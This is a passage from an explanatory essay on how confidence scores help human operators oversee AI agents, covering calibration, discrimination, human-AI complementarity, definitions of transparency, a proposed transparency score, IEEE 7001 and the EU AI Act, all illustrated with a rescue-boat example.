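Now suppose the two scores are 0.89 and 0.25, again in equal shares for illustration. Always accepting the agent's decision gives an accuracy of 0.57. Accepting the high-scoring decisions and reversing the low-scoring ones gives (0.89 + 0.75)/2 = 0.82, a gain of 25 percentage points. The AUROC is also higher, at 0.83, but the gain comes from the low score being below 0.5.

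The 0.9/0.6 score becomes useful once the operator can check some routes. Suppose the operator has time to check half of them by working out the answers independently, is right 80% of the time, and follows their own answer on the routes they check.

| Routes checked | Share of right decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 0.75 |
| A random half | 0.775 |
| The half scored 0.9 | 0.70 |
| The half scored 0.6 | 0.85 |
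| All | 0.80 |

Using the scores to choose which routes to check raises accuracy from 0.775 to 0.85. This is better than checking every route, because checking a route scored 0.9 replaces an answer that is 90% likely to be right with one that is 80% likely to be right.

When there are two possible plans and the operator picks the right one with probability a, checking a route with score p raises the chance of a correct choice by a − max(p, 1 − p). If a is 0.80, the gain is 0.20 at a score of 0.6 but only 0.05 at 0.25, where switching plans without checking is already right 75% of the time. The operator therefore gains most by checking routes with scores nearest 0.5. If a screen listed the lowest scores first, the operator would start with routes where a check adds little.

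These figures assume that the operator is equally accurate on all routes, but the routes that are hard for the agent may also be hard for a person. If the operator is right on 95% of the routes scored 0.9 and 65% of those scored 0.6, their overall accuracy is still 80%, but checking the low half now gives 0.775, no better than checking half at random, because the operator beats the agent by five points in both groups.

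Lin and colleagues similarly argue that, for language-model agents, whether intervening now would change the outcome matters more than how likely the run is to fail. They call the difference that intervening makes the intervention advantage. In the shoals, the boat had a low chance of success, but intervening offered no such advantage because the alternatives were worse than pressing on.

### When a mistake costs more than a success gains

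In a rescue, the two kinds of mistake rarely do equal harm. Let B be the gain from accepting a right decision and L the loss from accepting a wrong one, and let refusing mean cancelling the trip, with a value of zero. Accepting then gains pB − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive only if

p > L/(B + L).

If cancelling has a value R, the threshold becomes (L + R)/(B + L). For the doughnut truck, where B and L were 1 and R was −0.25, this gives the threshold of 0.375 found earlier.

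Suppose a right route gains 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, so the threshold for accepting a route is 0.75. With the 0.9/0.6 score, accepting all 100 routes earns 75 − 75 = 0 points, while accepting only the routes scored 0.9 earns 45 − 15 = 30. The score was worth nothing at equal stakes, but here it changes the decision on the half of the routes scored 0.6. It does so whenever the threshold lies between 0.6 and 0.9, which means a wrong route loses between 1.5 and 9 times what a right one gains.

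An operator who compares the score with a threshold needs the score to be calibrated. If the display showed 0.99 and 0.80 for the same routes, an operator who trusted the numbers would accept everything and earn 0 instead of 30, although the AUROC would be unchanged.

The AUROC also doesn't determine which of two calibrated scores is worth more. A second score might give 0.84 to 82 routes, 69 of which are right, and 0.33 to the other 18, 6 of which are right. The agent is still right on 75 routes, and the AUROC is again 0.70.

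| | Score of 0.90 or 0.60 | Score of 0.84 or 0.33 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Best result if a mistake costs 1 point | 50 | 56 |
| Best result if a mistake costs 7 points | 10 | 0 |

At equal stakes, the second score is better because it picks out a small group of routes that the operator should cancel. When a mistake loses 7 points, the threshold for letting a route run is 0.875. Only the first score puts any routes above that threshold, so an operator using the second should cancel every route.

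*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) makes the same point about resolution, the part of the Brier score that rewards sorting. It also describes a stricter test, Blackwell's criterion, for whether one calibrated score is at least as good as another for every decision. To pass, a score must be a mean-preserving spread of the other, meaning it splits the other's values into higher and lower ones with the same average. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.6 in equal shares are a spread of a constant 0.75, so they are never worse for an operator who uses them properly. Neither score in the table is a spread of the other, so designers can't choose between them without knowing the stakes.

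### What the operator already knows

All these sums credit the operator with no view of their own until they check. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, define the value of a signal S for someone who does have a view. The value v(S) is the reduction in expected loss that S allows if a person uses it in the best possible way. With H for what the human knows and A for what the AI provides, the AI's marginal value is

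v(A | H) = v(A, H) − v(H).

At equal stakes, the 0.9/0.6 score had no value on its own. An operator who judges every route with 80% accuracy gets 0.80 without the score. By following the agent on the routes scored 0.9 and their own judgement on the rest, they get 0.85, so the score's marginal value is 0.05. A score that is valuable on its own can also add nothing for an expert, if it only repeats what the expert has already seen. Amin and colleagues prove that the ratio of marginal to standalone value can be zero or any positive number.

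A score can't harm an operator who makes the best possible use of it, because they could ignore it, but people don't always use scores that way. Suppose an operator gives a route an 80% chance of being right because of the weather forecast, and the agent displays 80% because of the same forecast. If the operator starts from even odds and treats the two as independent evidence, they raise the odds from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1, or about 94%, although the true chance is still 80%. If a right route gains one point and a wrong one loses nine, accepting a route is worthwhile only when its chance of being right is above 90%. The operator would have refused this route without the score, but now they accept it and lose an average of one point per route.

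Amin and colleagues call this double counting correlation neglect and model its effects. When the human and the AI share little information, even a weak AI improves the human's decisions. With a moderate overlap, a weak AI makes them worse and only a strong one improves them. With a large overlap, showing the human the AI's advice is never the best arrangement, and the better of the two should decide alone. The exact boundaries between these cases depend on the model's assumption that people ignore the overlap completely, but ignoring part of it also leads to double counting.

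Nalisnick and colleagues found the same effect of overlap when software combined the predictions. They merged 28,997 image labels from 145 people with a network's probabilities, using a formula that treats the two as independent, and varied the network's calibration. The best-calibrated network never produced the best combined prediction, because the labels and the probabilities were based on the same images. In a second test, on skin lesions, a simulated human used only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location, while the network used only the picture. There the best-calibrated network did produce the best combined prediction.

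*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) found that participants left more than half of the value of an AI's predictions unused in a task where one clue was a flickering face. The predictions contained about 65% of the value that the best use of all the information could have given. People's decisions contained about 15% without the predictions and about 30% with them.

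### The fog that the agent cannot see

When an operator knows something relevant that the agent doesn't, even a perfectly calibrated score can leave a rational operator unable to find the best policy. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) proved this in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*. By "rational" they mean that the operator's policy is monotone: an operator who accepts a case at some level of their own confidence and some score would also accept it if either were higher.

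The rescue boat illustrates the proof. Its agent steers by satellite and has no sensor for fog. The agent proposes either a narrow channel, where fishing boats keep out of the way if they can see the rescue boat, or a route through open water, where it meets no other boats. The operator looks out of the window and is confident on clear days and doubtful in fog. The record over 200 trips is as follows.

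| | Clear, operator confident | Fog, operator doubtful | All trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow channel, score 0.8 | 76 of 80 succeed | 4 of 20 | 80 of 100 |
| Open water, score 0.7 | 56 of 80 succeed | 14 of 20 | 70 of 100 |

The score is perfectly calibrated. The operator's confidence is also well founded, since 83% of trips succeed when the operator is confident and 45% when the operator is doubtful. If a success gains 1 point, a failure loses 1 and a cancelled trip counts as zero, the operator should accept any trip whose chance of success is above 0.5. On clear days, that means accepting every trip. In fog, it means accepting the route scored 0.7 and cancelling the one scored 0.8. This policy earns 112 points.

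A monotone policy cannot do that, because it would have to refuse the higher score and accept the lower one at the same level of doubt. Accepting every trip earns 100 points. The natural use of the score, accepting only the higher-scored route in fog, earns 92. The best monotone policy ignores the score, cancels every trip in fog and earns 104.

Improving the usual kind of calibration wouldn't help, because 0.8 is already the true success rate given everything the agent observes. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show that there are infinitely many such cases, including ones where the score is as accurate as the agent's information allows. A score that is calibrated on average over clear and foggy days can be miscalibrated on the foggy days alone, when a higher score may not even mean a higher success rate.

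A competent skipper who knows that fog is worse in a narrow channel would earn 112 points, but by reasoning about the route, using information that the two confidence levels don't contain. The theorem applies instead to an operator who reduces what they know to a degree of confidence and weighs it against the agent's score. Under time pressure, or with an agent whose routes they can't inspect, an operator may have little more than the two confidence levels to rely on.

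Their remedy is *alignment* between the score and the operator's own confidence. Writing h for the operator's confidence before they see the score and b for the score, perfect alignment requires

Pr(right | h, b) ≤ Pr(right | h′, b′) whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′.

Alignment requires that if both parties are at least as confident in one case as in another, the first case is at least as likely to turn out right. The maximum alignment error is the largest violation of this condition, which in the fog example is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. With perfect alignment, some monotone policy is best. If no violation exceeds α, some monotone policy comes within α(B + 1.5L) of the best result per decision. This guarantee is loose. In the fog example, it allows a loss of 1.25 points per trip, while the actual loss is 0.04 points per trip, or 8 points over 200 trips.

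Designers can achieve alignment through *multicalibration*, which here means calibrating the score separately at each level of the operator's confidence. The display would then show 0.95 for the channel and 0.7 for open water on clear days, but 0.2 and 0.7 in fog. An operator who accepted anything above 0.5 would earn all 112 points. The agent still has no fog sensor, but the operator's confidence in effect serves as one. However, the operator has to enter their own confidence before seeing the score, and designers need a record of outcomes for every level of it.

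### Putting alignment to the test

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez first looked for the effect in existing data. In 15,063 judgements, 471 people decided which period a painting came from, whether a comment was sarcastic, which city a photograph showed or whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They stated their confidence before and after seeing an AI's. The higher the AI's confidence in "yes", the further they moved towards "yes", whatever their first opinion, as a monotone policy requires. People with advice outperformed the AI alone only on the city photographs, the task with the best alignment. On the income task, which had the worst alignment (a maximum error of 0.30), the AUROC was 79.9% for people with advice and 80.0% for the AI alone. The four tasks differ in many other ways, so the results don't establish a cause, and the researchers asked readers to treat the conclusion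 with caution.

*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) reports a follow-up experiment that varied alignment within one task. In it, 703 people played 24 rounds of a card game. In each round, the computer drew a card from a pile of 65 red and black cards, 21 of which the participant could see. The participant guessed the drawn card's colour and stated their confidence, then saw the AI's confidence and could revise the guess. The researchers chose the piles so that the AI's confidence was perfectly calibrated, and varied alignment by biasing which 21 cards were visible. In the least aligned group, participants saw too few red cards when the pile had more than the AI's confidence implied, and too many when it had fewer.

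The maximum alignment error was 0.20 in that group, 0.06 in the group with unbiased cards and 0.10 in the group with the opposite bias. When participants' first guess wasn't the best one, those in the two groups with lower error ended on the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often.

That difference probably overstates how much alignment helps a given operator. Biasing the cards changed what participants knew, as well as how their knowledge related to the score. In the least aligned group, the AI also disagreed with participants in fewer kinds of game, so it had fewer chances to correct a bad guess. A fourth group provides a cleaner comparison. It played with the same biased cards as the least aligned group, but with a score that the researchers had multicalibrated on the play of 302 other participants. The alignment error fell from 0.20 to 0.12, but participants ended on the best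 guess only about 2 points more often. The evidence for this gain was strong when the first guess had been good and weak when it had been bad. The researchers expect a larger gain from finer calibration with more data.

Alignment may also help operators learn how to use a score. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) shows that with perfect alignment, the best policy is a cut-off on the score for each level of the operator's own confidence. A confident operator might accept anything above 0.4, and a doubtful one only scores above 0.8. With four levels of confidence and 13 possible scores, the operator has four cut-offs to learn instead of the right action for 52 combinations. Without alignment, the benefit lost while learning over T decisions can grow in proportion to √(4 × 13 × T). With alignment, it grows no faster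 than √(4 × T log T), regardless of the number of possible scores.

The evidence for this comes from running learning programs on the recorded games and judgements, not from watching people learn. Programs that assumed a cut-off lost less than one that treated every combination separately, even though alignment was imperfect. The income task was again the exception. The theory also assumes that the learner finds out after every decision whether the proposal was right, but an operator who cancels a trip usually never finds out.

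The operator's own confidence also changes. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in themselves drifted towards the confidence that an AI displayed, and that the shift outlasted the collaboration. If designers fit a score to an operator's confidence, a few months of seeing that score could change the operator's confidence enough to misalign the two.

Such influence can also be useful. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* reports an experiment in which 300 novices judged how likely it was that white blood cells were cancerous. Each practised with a network that was right 94% of the time, and saw either its original, overly cautious probabilities, a well-calibrated version of them, or plain yes-or-no answers. When they then judged new cells without help, only the group that had seen the cautious probabilities was better calibrated than before, with a calibration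 error about a third lower. A calibrated score from such an accurate network is close to 0 or 100% on most images, so for a learner it adds little to the yes-or-no answer. The group that improved did so mainly by making more cautious judgements overall, and was not clearly better than the others at telling the cells apart.

### Two calibrated opinions and no safe rule

Suppose the operator and the agent are both calibrated, and the operator wants a simple rule for disagreements, such as following whoever is more confident. The table shows 100 routes on each of two coasts. The operator and the agent each give every route a chance of either 0.8 or 0.3.

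| Scores | Routes | Right on the north coast | Right on the south coast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0.8 | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| One 0.8, the other 0.3 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Both 0.3 | 40 | 15 | 5 |

On either coast, both parties are perfectly calibrated, and each alone would make 75 correct decisions by accepting routes it scores 0.8 and refusing routes it scores 0.3. They disagree on 20 routes, and each is right about 10 of them. Following the more confident party means accepting all the disputed routes, because 0.8 is further from 0.5 than 0.3 is. That yields 85 correct decisions on the south coast but only 65 on the north coast, fewer than either party alone. Accepting a route only if both score it 0.8 yields 85 in the north and 65 in the south, but the operator can't tell from the scores which coast they are on.

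*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that any fixed rule for combining the calibrated confidences of two parties, such as an operator and an agent, into a yes-or-no decision will sometimes do worse than the less accurate party, unless it essentially always defers to the same one. This includes averaging the scores and taking a majority vote. The only exception is deferring to a party that reports exactly 0 or 1, since a calibrated party is always right when it does. A score of 0.95 isn't enough, because the party may be right much less often in the cases where the other disagrees. To choose a rule, the operator needs a record of how often each party was right when they disagreed, which calibration doesn't provide.

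Designers could instead have software assign each case by comparing the agent's score with an estimate of the operator's accuracy. Nalisnick and colleagues show that this can also fall short when the operator has information that the software lacks. Suppose the agent is right 75% of the time on every type of route. The operator is right 95% of the time on the 30% of routes where they know the coast, and 60% elsewhere. The operator's average is about 71%, so software without data on which coasts the operator knows will assign every route to the agent. Sending the familiar routes to the operator would raise the share of right decisions from 75% to 81%. But Nalisnick and colleagues point out that software that could always make that choice might have to contain so much of the operator's knowledge that the operator would no longer be needed. It would be simpler to let operators claim the routes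 they know, though this depends on how well they judge their own competence.

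## Whether a confidence score measures transparency

A good confidence score lets an operator refuse most of the bad routes without knowing why the agent proposed them. Researchers who study operators define transparency in several ways, and whether such an agent is transparent depends on the definition.

### What transparency includes

In an influential definition from the US Army Research Laboratory, *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) describes transparency as how well an interface helps an operator comprehend the agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. The model draws on the psychology of situation awareness, which means perceiving what is going on, comprehending it and projecting what will happen next. It sorts the information an interface can provide into three levels.

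| Level | Information | Example for the rescue boat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goals and proposed action | Take the northern route to the casualties |
| 2 | Reasoning and constraints | The direct route crosses the shoals |
| 3 | Projected outcome, chance of success and uncertainty | Arrival in 24 minutes, 90% chance of success |

Outcome confidence belongs to level 3, where Chen and colleagues explicitly list the likelihood of success. Action confidence is harder to place. A score of 0.998 for the northern route shows how strongly the policy favored that route, which is a small part of level 2, but it doesn't predict anything about the trip.

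An interface doesn't have to provide all three levels. Chen and colleagues suggest that when time is short, the proposed action and its projected outcome may be enough for an informed decision, without the reasoning. A later account of the model, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), describes the levels as independent. By this definition, a screen showing a route and a success probability could be transparent enough for an operator with 25 seconds to decide.

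*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by an expert committee of the US National Academies, defines transparency more briefly as "the understandability and predictability of the system". It divides transparency into *display transparency*, a real-time understanding of what the system is doing, and *explainability*, an understanding, after the fact, of why it made a decision. The committee expects operators under time pressure to rely mostly on display transparency, because explanations take time to absorb.

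Confidence is one item on the committee's long list of what a display might need, alongside the system's purpose, plans, progress and limits. The report describes four kinds of uncertainty that matter to an operator. On the boat, the radar data may be incomplete, the agent may have mistaken a rock for a buoy, the storm may move differently from the forecast, and the chosen route may not reach the casualties. Outcome confidence covers only the last of these. A single percentage may reflect all four, but the operator can't tell from it whether to check the radar or the forecast.

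### On the screen or in the operator's head

Researchers also disagree about what transparency is. Chen and colleagues treat it as a property of the interface. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence department, defines it as the operator's awareness of the agent's behaviour, reliability and intention.

Verhagen (2026), in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, found that researchers had used each of the terms "transparency", "explainability", "interpretability" and "understandability" at least once to mean how understandable a system is to people. Verhagen proposes using "transparency" for the system's disclosure of information, "explainability" for its clarification of that information, and "interpretability" and "understandability" for the knowledge the person gains.

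The choice of definition determines how a designer would test the boat's transparency about its chances. Under Verhagen's definition, the designer can check that the figure is on the screen. Under Bhaskara's, the designer has to find out what the operator knows, because a figure that nobody reads, or that everybody misreads, does not make the boat more transparent.

An experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues, summarised in the 2018 account of the three-level model, shows that an agent can disclose more without operators understanding it better. Participants watched for threats in a simulated infantry mission while monitoring a robotic mule that carried supplies. Each participant used four versions of the mule's display. They understood the mule's reasoning and anticipated its future state better when the display included its predictions. Adding marks to show how uncertain the mule's information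 was did not improve their understanding further. The marks mainly concerned what the mule perceived around it, so a probability of success might have been more useful.

### The argument that a good score is transparency

The case for counting a confidence score as a measure of transparency has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent is transparent to the extent that its operator can foresee its errors.
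2. A score that is calibrated and discriminates well lets the operator foresee the agent's errors.
3. Such a score therefore measures the agent's transparency.

Both premises have some support. An agent whose errors surprise its operator is not predictable, and Bhaskara counts knowledge of an agent's tendency to err as part of transparency. Chen and colleagues define the goal of a transparent interface in signal detection terms, as high rates of both hits and correct rejections. They do not expect transparency to raise trust in general, because an operator who learns that an agent is unreliable should trust it less. There is also evidence that information about uncertainty can help operators refuse wrong advice. The National Academies cite an experiment by Mercado and colleagues in which adding this information to a planning agent's display raised the rate of correct rejections by 14% and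 the rate of hits by 2%.

The premise that transparency means foreseeable errors is too narrow, however. An operator who sees a success probability of 0.3 in the shoals knows that the trip will probably fail, but not whether the boat will run aground, turn back or drift until its fuel runs out. Operators also need to predict decisions that turn out well. For example, the crew of a second rescue boat must know which side of the headland the first boat will pass, even if both sides are safe.

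A defender of the score could answer that the premise applies to an operator who only approves or refuses routes. That operator mainly needs to know which routes will fail, and Chen and colleagues allow for leaving out the reasoning. This argument doesn't cover an operator who has to take over, because someone who takes the helm among rocks needs to know where the boat was heading and what it was avoiding.

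The premise about what a good score allows holds only for groups of decisions, because a calibrated score of 0.6 doesn't show which of the routes with that score will fail. It also requires familiar conditions and an operator who reads the score correctly.

The score also need not come from the agent. Suppose an experienced harbour master looks at each proposed route and writes a percentage on a whiteboard, and these percentages are as accurate as the best score. The operator can then foresee the agent's errors without learning anything about its goals or reasoning. The same is true if designers train a separate predictor on past trips to forecast which ones will fail.

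Even if both premises were true, they would show at most that displaying a good score makes an agent more transparent, not that the score's value on a particular route measures transparency. If its scores are accurate, an agent that reports 0.6 for a difficult route is as transparent about its chances as when it reports 0.9 for an easy one. A better candidate for measuring transparency in this narrow sense would be the score's discrimination over many decisions, such as its AUROC, or the operator's own d′ when using it.

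### An opaque boat and a readable one

Predicting an agent's errors can be very different from understanding the agent. In a hypothetical example, two boats each propose a correct route on 75 of 100 trips.

The network boat runs on a neural network that nobody can read, but its confidence score is excellent. It gives 0.96 to 75 routes, 72 of which are right, and 0.12 to the other 25, 3 of which are right. The score is calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.92. An operator who accepts the high-scoring routes and refuses the others makes the right choice on 94 of the 100 routes, but still can't predict which way the boat would go if the wind changed.

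The rule boat has no score. Its rule is to take the shortest route with at least three metres of water on the chart, but to stay north of the headland when waves exceed two metres. The operator can predict and explain every route. But the chart is old and the sandbanks have moved, so a quarter of the routes fail. The operator can't tell which ones will fail, so does best by accepting them all, which gives 75 good choices.

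If transparency means foreseeable errors, the network boat is more transparent. That is hard to accept, since its operator can't say what it will do next or why. The rule boat is more transparent under definitions that include intentions and reasoning. A rescue service that only needed to approve or refuse routes should still prefer the network boat, because it would save more people. That is a good reason to want the score, but the score doesn't make the network easier to understand.

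The advantage can shift when conditions change. Suppose the harbour office announces that a sandbank has moved into the eastern channel. The rule boat's operator knows the boat relies on the old chart and can work out at once which routes are dangerous. The network boat's operator has to hope the score will fall. Bhaskara describes a similar example from Lyons, who proposed an earlier model of transparency. A robot combines satellite images with ground sensor data to locate emergency zones. An operator who knows this can take control if someone has compromised the ground sensors, but a score computed from the same sensors might stay high.

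Operators can sometimes judge an agent's decisions without a confidence score or an understanding of how the agent made them. Notes for a National Academies panel mention successful systems with opaque algorithms that gave users enough context to judge each proposed solution. If the network boat displayed its route on an up-to-date depth chart, a skipper could see whether the route crossed a sandbank without knowing how the network had chosen it.

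### The Explainability-Transparency Score

One recent proposal combines confidence and transparency in a single number. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, designed software that investigates alerts on a computer network. It chooses from 18 actions, such as collecting more evidence or isolating a machine. Two learned policies evaluate each step. The "Blue Team" policy earns rewards mainly for stopping attacks, and the "Red Team" policy mainly for preventing unjustified interventions. The Explainability-Transparency Score (ETS) helps determine whether the software acts alone or refers the decision to a person:

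ETS = w₁ · clarity + w₂ · completeness + w₃ · confidence.

The three weights are non-negative and add up to 1. Each part is itself a weighted sum on a scale from 0 to 1:

clarity = α₁(1 − H(features)/ln d) + α₂ · local fidelity + α₃ · ranking stability

completeness = β₁ · state density + β₂ · H(actions nearby)/ln 18 + β₃ · attribution diversity

confidence = γ₁ · softmax margin + γ₂ · e^(−Var Q) + γ₃ · e^(−D).

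H is entropy, as in the earlier policy entropy measure. To measure clarity, the software estimates how much each of d input features contributed to the decision. The entropy of these contributions is low when a few features account for most of the decision. Local fidelity is high when a simple linear formula approximates the Blue Team's values well near the current state. Ranking stability is high when small changes to the input do not change the order of the best actions.

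Completeness is meant to measure how much relevant experience the decision is based on. One of its three terms, state density, is the share of stored training records that resemble the current state. The other two increase with the variety of actions in similar states and the variety of contributing features.

Confidence includes the softmax margin, a form of action confidence that is normally the gap in probability between the policy's two best actions. Var Q measures how much several estimates of the chosen action's value disagree, and D measures how far the two policies diverge. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad interpret a large divergence as a sign of uncertainty. But the two policies have different rewards, so they could disagree even if both had learned everything relevant about the network, just as a police officer and a defence lawyer may, given the same evidence, disagree about an arrest.

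Because the ETS adds its parts together, a high score on one part can offset a low score on another. With equal weights, a decision with 0.9 for clarity, 0.8 for completeness and 0.3 for confidence gets an ETS of 0.67. The ETS is the same if the clarity and confidence scores are swapped, even though the analyst should doubt a clear but uncertain recommendation and seek a better account of the evidence for a confident but obscure one.

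The clarity measure also does not depend on whether a person understands the decision. A decision based on one obscure network statistic would score well on feature entropy even if no analyst knew what the statistic meant.

### Terms that pull against each other

The entropy term in completeness can work against the margin term in confidence. The formula uses the entropy of the Blue Team's own policy in states close to the current one. If the policy behaves the same way in all these states, a clearly favoured action means a high margin but low entropy. The table shows what happens when one of the 18 actions is the favourite, the others share the remaining probability equally, and both terms have the same overall weight.

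| Probability of the favourite action | Entropy term | Margin term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.89 | 1.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 1.20 |
| 0.06 (no favourite) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

On these two terms, a policy that gives its most probable action a probability of 0.50 scores higher than one that gives it 0.90. Other weights would change the result, but raising that probability would still improve one term and worsen the other.

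Both can be high if each nearby state has a clearly preferred action and that action differs between states. A small change in the input then changes the recommended action, which lowers ranking stability and therefore clarity. Features create a similar tension, because clarity increases when a decision depends on few of them, while completeness increases with their diversity.

The paper's written definition of completeness partly avoids this problem, because it refers to the actions the software took in similar past states, not those its current policy ranks highest. A varied record would then show that the software had tried the alternatives before settling on one action, and that action could still lead by a clear margin. However, the training settings make such variety unlikely. The software keeps 500,000 records from 1.5 million training steps, and random exploration falls to 5% within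 the first 300,000 steps. If the oldest records are deleted first, as is usual, the remaining ones come from a period when the software mostly repeated the actions it ranked highest.

### Weights, thresholds and tests

To set the weights of the three parts, Zhang, Goel and Ahmad give each of a set of practice scenarios a reliability target R between 0 and 1. The target depends on whether the recommended action was correct, whether the reasoning was consistent with the software's causal model, and whether the output stayed stable under small changes. They then choose the weights that minimise

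Σⱼ (ETSⱼ − Rⱼ)².

If R recorded only whether the action was correct, this would amount to minimising the Brier score. The procedure therefore fits the ETS mainly to predict reliability. If clarity did not help to predict R, the best fit would give it a weight of zero, even though the score is named for transparency. Stability appears in both R and the clarity term, so some of clarity's weight comes from this overlap. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad acknowledge that the score represents the system's internal reliability, not human confidence in it.

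The software refers a decision to a person if the ETS falls below one threshold or the divergence D exceeds another. In the paper's example, an ETS of 0.82 is high enough for the software to proceed without a person. Elsewhere the paper describes three bands, in which the software may act alone on a high score, collects more evidence on a middle score and refers the decision to a person on a low score. The paper gives no threshold values or fitted weights, so another team could not reproduce the score from the paper.

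In the printed procedure, the software simulates or executes an action before computing its ETS. If it has executed the action, the analyst may be asked to review the isolation of a machine that is already offline. A designer who wanted the analyst to approve or block actions would need the software to compute the score before executing them.

Zhang, Goel and Ahmad tested their software without human participants, using CICIoT2023, a public collection of network traffic from connected devices under simulated attack. The software raised false alarms on 1.8% of harmless cases, compared with 8.4% to 11.2% for three other methods, but this result measures attack detection rather than transparency. They also report that high ETS values coincided with strong evidence and low divergence between the policies. Low divergence raises the ETS by definition, so part of this agreement was guaranteed. They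 propose that later studies measure how long analysts take to decide, how often they override the software and how heavy their workload feels. Until such studies are done, there is no evidence that analysts understand decisions with a high ETS any better than those with a low one.

### Asking people to rate the agent

Researchers can instead measure transparency by asking people to rate the agent. In *Increasing Transparency of Reinforcement Learning using Shielding for Human Preferences and Explanations*, Angelopoulos, Mangiacapra and colleagues (2023) asked 26 participants to rate a robot that was learning to cross a grid. Each participant placed the obstacles and the goal, and told the robot to pass obstacles clockwise or anticlockwise, or to keep to the north or south. They then saw the robot learn under four conditions, in which it followed their preference, explained its actions, did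 both, or did neither.

When the robot followed preferences, software called a shield replaced its chosen action with the preferred one if the preferred action was safe and had at least as high an estimated value. The explanations compared the action taken with the alternative, in the form "the robot chose this because if it had chosen that ...".

Participants rated three qualities from 1 to 7. *Legibility* was how well they understood why the robot moved as it did, *predictability* how well they understood what it would do next, and *expectability* how far it behaved as they expected. A statistical model of how the ratings varied together supplied the weights for an overall score:

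T = 0.385 · legibility + 0.352 · predictability + 0.299 · expectability.

The weights should add up to 1 but come to 1.036, so a robot with top marks for everything would score 7.25 on a seven-point scale. The excess is spread almost evenly over the three weights and hardly affects comparisons between conditions.

The robot that followed people's preferences and explained itself scored higher on transparency than the robot in any other condition. The robot that only explained itself did not score significantly higher than the one that did neither, and it scored lower than the one that only followed preferences. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest that people felt disregarded when the robot explained itself but ignored what they had asked for. After a strict correction for the six pairwise comparisons among the four conditions, only the differences between the robot that did both and the two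 that ignored preferences would remain significant.

These ratings measure whether people feel they understand the agent, which the ETS does not. But that feeling can be mistaken, and the experiment didn't check it by having participants predict the robot's next move. Expectability may also partly measure obedience, since a robot that goes clockwise when told to will behave as expected. No condition included a confidence score, so the experiment can't show whether displaying one would have raised the ratings.

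To test this directly, researchers could stop the boat at random moments and ask operators what it will do next, why, and whether it will succeed. They could do this with and without the score on the screen, and compare the answers with what the boat did. A good score should improve the answers about success. If it improved only those answers, it would have made the agent's errors easier to predict without making the agent easier to understand.

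### What a technical standard asks for

Designers who want to claim that an agent is transparent can use IEEE 7001, a standard from the engineering association IEEE (2021) that sets measurable, testable levels of transparency for autonomous systems. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft, which defines transparency as a transfer of information from the system or its designers that is honest, relevant to the causes of a decision, and meaningful to the person who receives it.

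A confidence score could fail any of these conditions. The standard excludes false or deceptive information, which counts against a badly calibrated score even if nobody meant to mislead. Whether a score is relevant to causes depends on where it comes from. If the boat's policy chose the northern route because it estimated a 90% chance of success there, that estimate is part of the cause, but a figure from a separate predictor that played no part in the choice is not, even if it is accurate. A percentage is also hardly meaningful to an operator who doesn't know what it refers to.

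The standard has separate requirements for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For each group, transparency runs from level 0 to level 5, and an assessor checks whether the system demonstrably has the property that a level requires. IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* summarises the users' need as a simple way to understand what the system is doing and why. A percentage does not answer either of the questions that the care robot in Winfield and colleagues' example can answer: "why did you do that?" and, at a higher level, "what would you do if I fell down?"

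The same score could be more useful to the other groups. An accident investigator with a log of the boat's scores could see whether the estimated chance of success fell before the collision or stayed high until the end. A certifier could compare years of scores with outcomes. Both would also need the rest of the record, which for an investigator includes the events that led up to the accident and, ideally, the agent's internal decision process.

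### European law and aviation guidance

The European Union's AI Act sets binding requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires such a system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use that output appropriately. The system's instructions must describe, among other things, its accuracy, its limitations and the foreseeable circumstances that could create risks. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its capacities and limitations, watch for malfunctions, remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it.

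Neither article requires a confidence score, and a score alone would not satisfy them. A score could help an operator interpret a proposed route and decide whether to override it, but it would not describe the conditions in which the agent fails or provide a way to stop the boat. A misleading score could make compliance harder, because showing 99% confidence beside a bad route encourages the excessive reliance described in Article 14.

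These requirements do not apply yet. An amending law known as the AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, shortly before the original deadline of 2 August. Most obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. These systems include software that dispatches emergency services, so the obligations could cover an agent that decides which rescue boat to send. For high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, the start date is August 2028, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

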